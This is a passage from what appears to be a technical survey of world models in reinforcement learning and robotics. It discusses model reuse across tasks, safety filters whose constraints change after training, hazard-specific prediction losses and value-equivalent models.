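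Theory also suggests that reusing a model helps only once there are many tasks. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves a theorem for small problems that compares imitating an expert with planning in a model shared by all tasks. Sharing favors planning because each recorded transition improves the model for every task, while a demonstration helps only with its own task. Planning has the better guarantee once the number of tasks exceeds roughly $H^4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\epsilon$, where $H$ is the length of a task and $\epsilon$ the acceptable loss of return. With 68 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 27 million tasks. These are worst-case guarantees, so the practical threshold may be far lower. The planner also needs a way to compute the reward on a task it has not seen.

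### Changing the constraint after training

A few studies have changed the constraint. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on 4,000 simulated drives with random actions and no failure labels. They then trained a safety filter inside that model, treating any image from the data as something the user might later forbid. After training, the user shows the filter a picture of the situation to avoid.

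In runs that started from states where safety was possible, the filter kept the car safe 92.4% of the time, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed constraint (90.8%). This is good evidence that a model trained only to predict can be used to enforce constraints chosen after training. But similarity in the model's raw internal state was a poor guide to which situations a user would consider alike, and relying on it lowered the safe rate to 83.6%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an additional network on the car's true positions to measure similarity.

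That network produced a compact code containing position but not heading, because heading was irrelevant to similarity. When the filter used only this code, the safe rate dropped to 50.4%, because safe control also requires heading, which largely determines where a car will be next. The full method is also limited to constraints that resemble images in the world model's training data.

Other methods can take a new cost limit after training. *GAS* (2026), which trains on recorded data, kept to the limit across the whole range tested, whereas CDT, an earlier method, exceeded tight limits and was too cautious with loose ones. The agents in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use their recent experience to adjust to new tasks and different cost budgets without changing their parameters.

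If the model lacks the relevant information, meeting a stricter requirement can make the robot much less useful. For the arm with the opaque bottle, Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold at which the filter should let through only about 12% of spilling movements. With a full bottle, 14% of trials ended in a spill whether or not the filter used touch sensing. With an empty bottle, where every movement was harmless, the filter with touch sensing allowed 60% of movements and the one without allowed only 18%. The calibration relies on future trials resembling the recorded ones, so a new hazard would require recording new failures.

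There seems to be no published experiment that changes a constraint after training and compares a likelihood-trained model with a decision-aware one while keeping the rest of the agent fixed.

### Reuse or specialise?

The case for likelihood is that correct transition probabilities work for any reward, cost or limit, so engineers can change these and plan again without retraining the model. But a model learns accurate probabilities only where it has enough data and capacity. A likelihood-trained model of the hospital may predict well in the main corridor and very poorly in the service passage, and it will then fail in the service-passage example just as a decision-aware model does. It has a greater advantage over the decision-aware model with the trays and the isolation sign, because the robot has passed them many times and a prediction loss includes them whether or not they affect the reward.

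One compromise is to add a prediction loss aimed at the hazard. Kim and colleagues did this for the pan of wax by training a model to predict infrared images as well as colour ones, with only colour images as input. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 15% for the filter from the ordinary colour model. The added loss improved the model's prediction of what lifting the pan would do, but the colour image still revealed little about the temperature, so the filter acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. Engineers can use this method only for hazards they can measure during training.

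*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes a world model in which part of the internal state consists of explicit symbols. The model reconstructs observations from the whole state but predicts reward only from the symbols. Engineers can then replace the reward function without collecting new data, provided they can express the new reward in the same symbols. For example, a reward that depends on an isolation sign would require a symbol for that sign.

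Engineers can also stay with value equivalence and widen the set of functions. Suppose they store ten past policies and want the model to give the correct reward value for each, along with the correct cost values for five hazards they can foresee. That makes 60 functions, each matched under its own policy, so they impose at most 60 equations per state. With 68 states and four actions, the transition probabilities from each state have $4\times67=268$ degrees of freedom, so the model can still leave out a lot of detail. It can handle a tighter limit if one of the stored policies meets that limit, and a new cost if that cost is one of the five or a weighted sum of them. A hazard that nobody foresaw has no function in the set, so only a prediction loss would train the model to represent it, and would do so only weakly if the hazard fills a few pixels.
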